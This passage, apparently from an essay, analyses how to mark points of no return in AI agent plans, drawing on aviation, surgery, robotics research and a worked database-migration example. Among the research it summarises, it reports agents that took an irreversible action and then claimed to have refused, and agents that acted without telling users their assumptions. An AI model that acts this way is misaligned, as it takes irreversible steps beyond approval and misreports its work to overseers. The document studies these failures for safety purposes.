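The program can find the earliest point from which the agent can safely continue similarly, by working backwards from the completed task and assuming the specified failure happens. Any state from which the agent can neither abort nor continue safely is in a dilemma zone, and the program can find these states before the agent starts.

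### Adding chance

Few ways back are certain to work. Instead of sorting states into "can return" and "cannot", the program can give each state s a number R(s), the highest achievable probability of getting back to safety. R is 1 for a safe state. For any other state,

R(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In words, the program multiplies the chance of each possible result by the chance of getting back from there, adds these up for each action, and keeps the best action.

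Suppose an agent orders 200 printed T-shirts for an event, and the safe outcome is to have no order and lose no money.

| State | What has happened | Best chance of getting back |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Nothing yet | 1 |
| S1 | The agent has saved a draft order | 1 |
| S2 | The agent has placed and paid for the order | 0.95 |
| S3 | The printer has prepared the design | 0.6 |
| S4 | The printer has printed the shirts | 0 |

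The figure for S2 combines two ways of cancelling. A web form works 80% of the time, and if it fails, a phone call works 75% of the time, so the chance of cancelling is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.75) = 0.95. This assumes the two fail independently, but if the form fails because the printer has already started work, the call will probably fail too.

The latest safe stop is S2 with a threshold of 0.9 and S1 with a threshold of 0.99. The point of no return thus depends on how much risk the user accepts, which should depend on the stakes. A user might accept a 5% chance of being stuck with a $50 order, but probably not with a $50,000 one.

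The calculation must also allow for steps with uncertain results. Suppose the printer handles one order in ten immediately, so placing an order has a 10% chance of leading straight to S4. Before the agent places the order, the chance of being able to get back is then (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.855. That is below even the lower threshold of 0.9, so the agent should treat S1 as the latest safe stop.

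The answer also depends on the time. If a reply to the form takes ten minutes and the phone line closes at 17:00, an agent that wants to cancel at 16:55 should call first and use the form afterwards. After 17:00 only the form is left, so the chance falls to 0.8 and S2 no longer meets the threshold.

The probabilities have to come from records or tests, and high thresholds require a lot of data. To be 95% confident that cancelling works at least 90% of the time, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. To be equally confident that it works at least 99% of the time, the tester needs 299.

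Some planning methods don't use probabilities. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues call an action weakly reversible if, whatever its result, the agent could get back with luck, and strongly reversible if some strategy is sure to get back eventually. Weak reversibility doesn't distinguish a 95% chance of getting back from a 60% chance. Strong reversibility can be misleading when time is short, because an agent that keeps redialling to cancel a shirt order may get through only after the shirts are printed. Canonaco and colleagues therefore add a budget, and suggest that an agent ask a person before taking any action if the cost of undoing it has no acceptable upper limit.

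*POLAR*, the system that shows how to undo an action before it is taken, searches backwards through a hand-written table of undo steps. It gives the whole undo sequence the score of its weakest step and, in its main test, blocked any action whose sequence scored below 0.80. The score ignores how the chances of failure add up over several steps, so it is not a probability of success. In simulated customer service, the system raised average task scores in eight of 18 combinations of model and type of service, and often lowered them for stronger models. These task scores don't measure how much harm the system prevented.

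### Robots and learning from data

Robot designers work with a similar set of states. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) defines an inevitable collision state as one bound to lead to a collision within a given time. A robot moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from a wall ahead, in a corridor too narrow to turn in, it is already in such a state.

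The robot's designers know its speed and brakes. Where nobody can write down such a model, a program can try to learn from past experience which changes are reversible. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a 2021 method called reversibility-aware reinforcement learning also trains a classifier to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. For example, the recorded experience may include a vase going from whole to broken but never from broken to whole. But a change can also look irreversible merely because nobody has tried to undo it.

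Also in 2021, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues applied a related idea to intensive care in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They defined a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, and trained neural networks to identify such states in records of patients with sepsis. The more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead end, the more strongly their rule discourages it. They found dead ends in the data, and some of the treatments their rule favoured differed from those doctors had given. But hospital records cannot show whether an untried treatment would have saved a patient, so a predicted dead end does not prove that the patient was beyond help.

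Later work tried to act on such predictions. The system in *When to Ask for Help* checks whether a learning agent has reached an irreversible state, so that a person can intervene. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for using one threshold everywhere and for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead, so that it misses longer ways back. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent gets back, and adds a rollback. The rollback works well in a simulator, which can restore an earlier state on command, but it can't reverse a physical action such as printing a shirt.

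### Asking a language model

Most AI agents have no formal model of their surroundings, so their developers may ask a language model which steps are irreversible. Few studies have directly tested how well this works.

*From Interaction to Impact* (2024) asked five models to sort actions in phone apps into five kinds of reversibility, including actions that the user can undo only within a time limit. The models were right 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. These models are now old, and the answer key was uncertain because the first two human annotators agreed on reversibility in only 55.5% of cases. The models also tended to overestimate an action's impact, and one rated clearing an already empty calculator history as significant.

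People who classify tools by reversibility still disagree. Waghmare and Sufi compared a draft list of ratings for 148 tools with a second set, in which a reviewer mostly approved an AI's suggestions. The ratings matched for 75 tools, and the second set was stricter for 67 and more lenient for six. Many differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it. A model is unlikely to answer correctly if the question omits these details.

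Other studies test related abilities. *WebGuard* (2025) asked models to identify high-risk actions on websites, which are often irreversible, and even the leading models of the time missed more than 40% of them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents abstain when they should, using paired tasks so that an agent couldn't do well by always refusing. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

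*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) examined whether models could detect that a planning task had no solution, which is like recognising a dead end before setting out. The models rarely detected unsolvable tasks, but they almost never misclassified a solvable task as unsolvable. Some of them, such as GPT-4o, were old by then.

Newer models can make the opposite mistake. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured a coding agent's chance of success from many intermediate points in 47 failed runs by restarting it about 331 times per run. They placed the point of no return at the first step after which they could be 95% confident that this chance was, and stayed, at 15% or less. They also asked four language models to name the first mistake in each run, with ten successful runs mixed in.

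| Test | Problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable planning tasks, all models | 328 of 360 | 1 of 1,440 |
| Failed coding runs, OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
| Failed coding runs, GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |

GPT-6 Astra reported problems in nearly every failed run, but also in most of the successful ones. Locating a failure was much harder than noticing it. Only 7 of the four models' 188 answers on failed runs named the step where the agent's chances of success fell most. That step was usually an ordinary one, such as reading a file, after which the agent settled on a wrong explanation of the bug.

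We can learn little about irreversible actions from these results, because Shen and colleagues measured whether the agent could still finish its task, not whether it could return to safety. The agent could always have discarded its changes and started again. The models also judged completed runs, whereas a user needs the point of no return marked before the agent starts.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested prediction more directly by having seven models forecast whether an agent's current or later actions would break safety rules. Overall accuracy was sometimes high even when a model missed many risky actions, because most actions were harmless. Several models also became much worse at detecting risks beyond the next action, which is a serious weakness if they are meant to warn someone several steps ahead.

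Blocking actions on the basis of such forecasts can raise an agent's safety score even if the forecasts are poor, because an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. With one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the forecasts, it rose further, to 90.1, but the task completion score fell to 13.7.

A mark in a plan may change how the agent behaves. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some agents held back from an irreversible action when two records matched a user's request equally well. Agents went ahead more often when they read in the tool's description that the action could be undone, and they rarely told the user which record they had assumed. Wrongly marking a step as reversible could therefore be worse than leaving it unmarked.

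### Effects missing from the model

The backward calculation is only as accurate as its model of what each action does. If the model leaves out an effect, the program may report a probability of 1 for a return that is impossible, and nothing in the result will look wrong.

Business software makes this likely, because organisations add their own automatic rules. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system with more than 4,000 such rules and 55 larger automatic processes. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. Once the employee has more than three items, one process lowers their security clearance, and a second then takes away any equipment that requires the higher clearance. The agent sees only that its own assignment succeeded.

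Removing the item would not restore the clearance or the other equipment unless further rules did so, but a planner that doesn't know about these processes would treat removal as enough to reverse the assignment. When models predicted the changes that actions would cause, their accuracy was below 30%. They completed only 2% to 8% of the longer tasks without breaking a constraint, and 14% to 30% when they had a log of every change to the database. The models dated from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a rule that an agent can't see is hard for any model to predict.

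An agent with permission to read the rules could look them up. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) describes an agent that searches a system's current settings before it predicts the effects of an action. This is safer than relying on what the model learned in training because, as *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) points out, organisations revise their rules. For the same reason, a mark that was right when the user approved the plan may be wrong by the time the agent reaches it.

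The classifier in *Can You Undo It?* treats unknown tools as irreversible. That rule would not have helped in the equipment example, because the tool was known and only its side effects were hidden. Testing the assignment and its removal in a copy of the system would have exposed those side effects, if the copy ran the same rules and the tester checked the employee's clearance as well as the equipment.

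## What the cases share, and an AI plan marked on that pattern

A program that models every step can calculate where a plan's point of no return lies. The people who approve the plan also need to know what to do on each side of that point, who decides, and what would make the calculation wrong. Pilots, flight controllers and surgeons each have their own rules for this because their operations are different.

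### The cases side by side

| Operation | Mark | What it stands for | Time to decide | Is pausing safe? | Is continuing safe? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner takeoff | V1 | Enough runway left to stop | A second or two | No | Usually, even after an engine failure | Stopping too late or without need |
| Flight to a remote airfield | Point of safe return | Enough fuel to get home | Minutes | No, because waiting burns fuel | Only if the weather holds | Relying on an old or wrong forecast |
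| Shuttle launch | "Negative return" call | Enough propellant to get back to Florida | Seconds | No | Usually, because another abort mode is open | Too few aborts to tell |
| Pancreatic cancer removal | Inspection of the artery before the main cuts | Whether all the cancer can come out | Minutes, or longer for a laboratory test | Yes | Only if the artery is free of tumour | Inspecting the artery after the cuts |
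| Gallbladder removal | Critical view of safety | Whether this is the right duct to cut | Usually several minutes | Yes | Yes, once the surgeon has the full view | Feeling sure of the wrong duct |
| Software saga | Pivot step | Whether the program can still offset the earlier steps | Until a reservation expires | Usually, before the pivot | Yes, if the program can repeat the remaining steps until they work | Leaving a step that may fail until after the pivot |

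Pilots continue after V1 because they cannot pause and the aircraft can usually fly. Surgeons can pause, so they wait for evidence before they cut. An AI agent can usually wait too, for an answer before it takes an irreversible step. Afterwards it may be more like the crew bound for Antarctica, who lost the option of turning back as time passed.

A mark misleads when it no longer matches the condition it stands for, as V1 did at Munich. A clock time in an agent's plan can mislead in the same way.

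No mark in a plan can help if the fault appears only after the last point where stopping is safe, as the jammed elevator at Ypsilanti and the leaking booster joint on Challenger did. In such cases, safety depends on what people check before they commit.

### What a plan annotation should hold

A plan annotation is information attached to the steps of a plan before it runs. The comparison suggests that it should hold seven things:

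- **The latest safe stop**, as a condition that a program can measure. V1 is useful because the airspeed indicator shows it, whereas nobody can measure "soon after the switch".
- **The response time allowed**, divided into detecting a fault, deciding, and starting to stop, as for the driver at the amber light.
- **The exits open in each stage**, as in the calls to Shuttle crews.
- **The reasons that justify stopping in each stage**, like those that airlines set for a takeoff.
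- **The check required before commitment.** It should apply even when nobody has doubts, because most surgeons who cut the wrong duct felt sure of it.
- **The observations that void the mark**, including a missing report, as on the Norfolk Island flight.
- **Who may call a stop**, and who takes over if that person doesn't answer.

Engineers who move databases already write down several of these. Redgate's *How to ensure successful deployment of a cloud migration* advises them to name a point of no return in the plan. *Migration Rollback Strategies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends agreed triggers for going back, named decision-makers and a time limit. If the team can't explain the problem and its solution within that limit, it should go back.

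Proposals for AI agents focus on whether someone can undo an action. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Their record for a tool can also include a time window for undoing its action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes similar labels, adds "pausable", and calls for more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. Neither proposal combines all seven items, nor does *POLAR*. The combination is an inference from the cases, and nobody has tested it.

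The law gives little guidance on who may call a stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop or when the system may run again.

Letting everyone call a stop doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An annotation should therefore name one person who has to watch, even if others may intervene.

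### Moving a shop's orders to a new database

Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to move its orders to a new database. The agent plans to copy the orders, switch the shop over, email the customers, and delete the old copy.

After the switch, 200 orders a minute go to the new database and none go to the old one. If the shop rolls back, a tool has to move those orders to the old database, and it can move at most 12,000. The shop reaches that limit after 12,000 / 200 = 60 minutes, so the rollback must be sending new orders to the old database again by minute 60.

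The team needs 5 minutes to start the rollback, 10 to decide on it and up to 15 to detect a fault. Working backwards:

- They must begin the rollback by 60 − 5 = minute 55, when the new database holds 11,000 new orders. This is the latest safe stop.
- They must have detected the fault by 55 − 10 = minute 45.
- The fault must have arisen by 45 − 15 = minute 30.

A fault that arises at minute 40 may go unnoticed until minute 55. The team would then decide by minute 65 and have the rollback running by minute 70. By then the rollback would have to carry 14,000 orders, but it has room for only 12,000. The plan officially allows a rollback until minute 55, but only faults that arise in the first 30 minutes are sure to be caught in time.

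Some faults take much longer to detect. If the new database calculates sales tax wrongly, the shop may not notice for days. Any fault that takes more than 45 minutes to detect will be found too late, even if it was there from the start, so the team has to look for such faults before the switch.

They could also return to the old database without the tool. AWS describes this as the simplest fallback, but the shop would lose every order placed since the switch. The database would look as it did before, which could hide the loss, as with the file that Waghmare and Sufi restored.

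The annotation for the plan might look like this:

| | Before the switch | From the switch to minute 55 | From minute 55 to deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits | Discard the new copy | Go back with every order | Repair the new database, or go back and re-enter some orders by hand |
| Reasons to stop | Any unexplained difference between the copies | Lost, duplicated or wrong orders | Any doubt about the data, which holds up the emails and the deletion |
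| Check before the next stage | The copies match and the rollback has worked in a rehearsal | Sample orders are correct from checkout to warehouse | A backup of the old copy restores correctly |
| Who may call a stop | The agent or any engineer | The engineer on duty; the agent may hold its own next steps | The engineer on duty or the shop's owner |

The marks are void if orders arrive faster than 200 a minute, if the carrying tool fails a test, or if the monitoring program stops reporting.

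General advice can conflict with a mark. AWS's guidance suggests trying to fix a critical but isolated problem first if the repair should take less than two hours. Here, a team that spent even one hour on a repair could no longer go back without losing orders.

The plan also needs an earliest safe continuation. Suppose the specified failure is a crash of the new database's main server, and engineers finish testing a standby server at minute 90. If the main server crashes between minutes 55 and 90, the shop can neither abort nor continue safely, like a driver in the dilemma zone. The engineers can remove this gap by testing the standby before the switch.

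### If traffic doubles

If orders arrive at 400 a minute, they reach the tool's limit after 30 minutes instead of 60. The response takes as long as before, so the time left for a fault to arise shrinks by much more than half.

| Latest moment for | 200 orders a minute | 400 orders a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The fault to arise | Minute 30 | Minute 0 |
| The team to detect it | Minute 45 | Minute 15 |
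| The rollback to begin | Minute 55 | Minute 25 |
| The rollback to be running | Minute 60 | Minute 30 |

At the higher rate, the team can be sure of catching only a fault that was present at the moment of the switch.

The rate can also change after the switch. Suppose a fault arises at minute 15 and traffic doubles at minute 20. At the old rate, the rollback would have been running by minute 45 with 9,000 orders to carry, which is within the limit. With the increase, it has (20 × 200) + (25 × 400) = 14,000 to carry, which is 2,000 too many.

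The annotation should therefore state the latest safe stop as a condition that uses the current rate. With N for the number of orders in the new database since the switch and r for the number arriving each minute, the team can still begin the rollback if

N + 5r ≤ 12,000.

At 200 orders a minute, N can be up to 11,000. At 400 it can be only 10,000, because more orders arrive during the five minutes it takes to start. So a fixed order count would also be wrong, though less wrong than a fixed time.

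A program can check this condition every minute, but it shouldn't void the mark every time the database changes. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, distinguish changes that make a planned action unsafe from those that only update a record. A corrected customer address doesn't affect the rollback, but a doubled order rate does, even if every existing record stays the same.

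One way the shop can gain time is to switch at night, when perhaps 50 orders a minute arrive. The tool then reaches its limit after four hours, and the team can catch any fault that arises in the first three and a half hours, provided traffic stays low.

It can also close the checkout as soon as someone detects a fault, so that no more orders arrive while the team decides. At 200 orders a minute, this moves the last catchable fault from minute 30 to minute 45, but the shop takes no orders for about 15 minutes, which would delay or lose about 3,000 orders. Pausing only the agent would not help, because customers would keep ordering.

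A more thorough solution is to keep another database up to date with the new orders. *Rollback Plan*, a guide from the database company Cockroach Labs, describes copying each new order back to the original database. AWS warns that engineers can't fully test this route until after the switch. It prefers to send the orders on to a third database, a replica of the old one, because engineers can test the whole chain beforehand. The limit of 12,000 would then disappear as long as the copying kept up. But if the new database recorded a wrong price, the third would receive it too.

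### Emails and deletion

Suppose the agent emails customers at minute 10 with a new link to their order history, and the link stops working when the shop switches back at minute 40. The agent can send a correction as a compensating action, but it can't unsend the first email, and some customers will read only one of the two. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends describing an undo by its consequences, because cancelling a command doesn't remove information that has already gone out.

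The emails don't help the shop test the new database, so the agent should hold them until the team has checked the new orders and no longer expects to return to the old database. *Cordon* holds outside effects in the same way. Sending the first few hundred emails separately would also limit the damage from a mistake in the text.

After minute 55, the old copy is no longer enough for a complete return, but engineers can still use it to repair records that the agent copied wrongly. Deleting it would remove that option. Storage costs little compared with losing old orders, so the shop might keep the copy for a month. The agent shouldn't delete it merely because deletion is the next step in the plan.

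### Why an agent should not simply continue

The takeoff rule works because an aircraft can usually keep flying after a failure. It fits many AI plans badly, because they often have no tested way to continue after a failure, but people can usually pause them with little loss.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the British bank TSB moved its roughly 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, mainly in a single, "irreversible" step. It had planned to test its two new data centres running together but tested only one. After the move, configuration errors across the two centres caused customers' app and internet banking sessions to fail.

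TSB had plenty of approval stages, and its board and senior managers took a series of decisions between 10 and 22 April. But the first decision, made a week before the final test report arrived, committed the bank to leaving its old platform, and nobody told the board about the decision to test only one centre. The regulator fined TSB £18.9 million, after a discount for settling. More approvals would not have helped unless one of them had depended on the missing test.

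The mark at minute 55 in the shop's plan should therefore mean that the team can no longer go back without losing orders, not that the agent should carry on with the emails and the deletion. The shop can keep selling from the new database while the agent waits and engineers investigate. This rule, too, is an inference from comparing the cases.

Pausing can also do harm. If the agent stops halfway through the switch, some of the shop's servers may write to the old database and others to the new one, which is worse than either finishing the switch or going back. The plan should mark such stretches, keep them short, and require the agent to reach the nearest safe state before it pauses. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such provisions rarely specify what counts as safe.

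A stop also has to reach everything the agent has started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs an agent and its tools, notes that a tool can still run after a stop is requested if the software checks for one only once per step. Killing a running tool can lose partial work. In the shop, stopping the agent might leave an email service still sending a queue of 50,000 messages.

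### Marks without certification trials

V1 is based on certification trials. For aviation software, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives a limit of one failure per billion hours for critical functions such as flight control, and argues that AI regulation lacks comparable measurable thresholds. The marks in an agent's plan could therefore look as precise as V1 but have far less evidence behind them.

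This objection is strongest for the agent's own behaviour. Nobody can certify that the agent will notice a fault within 15 minutes, and a new version of the model may behave differently. But most of the numbers in the shop's plan describe ordinary software. Engineers can time the rollback on a copy of the system and test the tool with 12,000 orders. AWS's checklist calls for a rollback drill within the 30 days before a migration. An ordinary monitoring program can count the orders and raise the alarm, so the mark doesn't depend on the agent noticing it.

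A few rehearsals still provide little evidence about rare failures. The annotation should include how many rehearsals the team has run and under what load, so that the approver can judge how reliable the five-minute figure is.

### When the planner mislabels a step

The agent that writes the plan may call a step reversible when it isn't, and people make this mistake too. Waghmare and Sufi had classed saving a change in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, as restorable. The documented undo worked in ordinary tests. But when the user was partway through merging two sets of changes, the undo restored the files and lost the record that a merge was under way.

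Labels from different sources also disagree. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own draft classes with the labels that came with 481 tools and found that 118 differed. For 61 of those 118, the choice of label would change whether a user had to approve the action. The draft classes may be wrong too, so the comparison doesn't show which source is better.

The shop can reduce the risk by using a simple program, rather than the agent, to get the numbers and do the subtraction. The program can take the 12,000 from the tool's tested limit and the order rate from the sales log. If a number is missing, the program should treat the step as irreversible.

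Hidden side effects are a problem here too. Suppose the new database automatically sends each order to the warehouse for shipping. After a rollback, the old database might list those orders as unshipped, and the warehouse would ship them again. A rehearsal would expose this only if someone followed a few test orders all the way to the warehouse.

### False confidence

A mark may encourage the risk it was meant to limit. Some agents in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* acted more readily when they could undo the action, and people might do the same. A team that sees "rollback possible until minute 55" could spend 54 minutes trying to repair a fault and only then discuss rolling back. Pilots make a similar mistake when they treat V1 as the speed at which to start deciding.

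The display should therefore show the next relevant deadline. If someone detects a fault at minute 20, the team has until minute 45 to investigate and must then begin the final ten-minute decision. After minute 30, the display should also warn that a new fault may appear too late for a complete rollback, even though rollback is still available.

### Too many approvals

If every mark produces a question, marks will add to the requests that users already tend to approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to carry out individual actions. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated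 check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than real users. But evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between their first tenth of reviews and their last. The agents' code may have improved over the period, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

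Part of the problem with user review is what the requests contain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the request showed a command without its effect on the files, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

The usual remedy is to ask for human approval less often. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Even this can produce many requests. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, the rules would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per run.

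Marks could help here if people review them with the whole plan rather than one step at a time. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some who rejected plans probably disliked the approach without seeing any danger, but they had at least read enough to object. The shop's owner would approve the plan with its marks and the text of the email, confirm the switch once the rehearsal had succeeded, and confirm the deletion a month later. The agent could copy thousands of orders between these approvals without asking.
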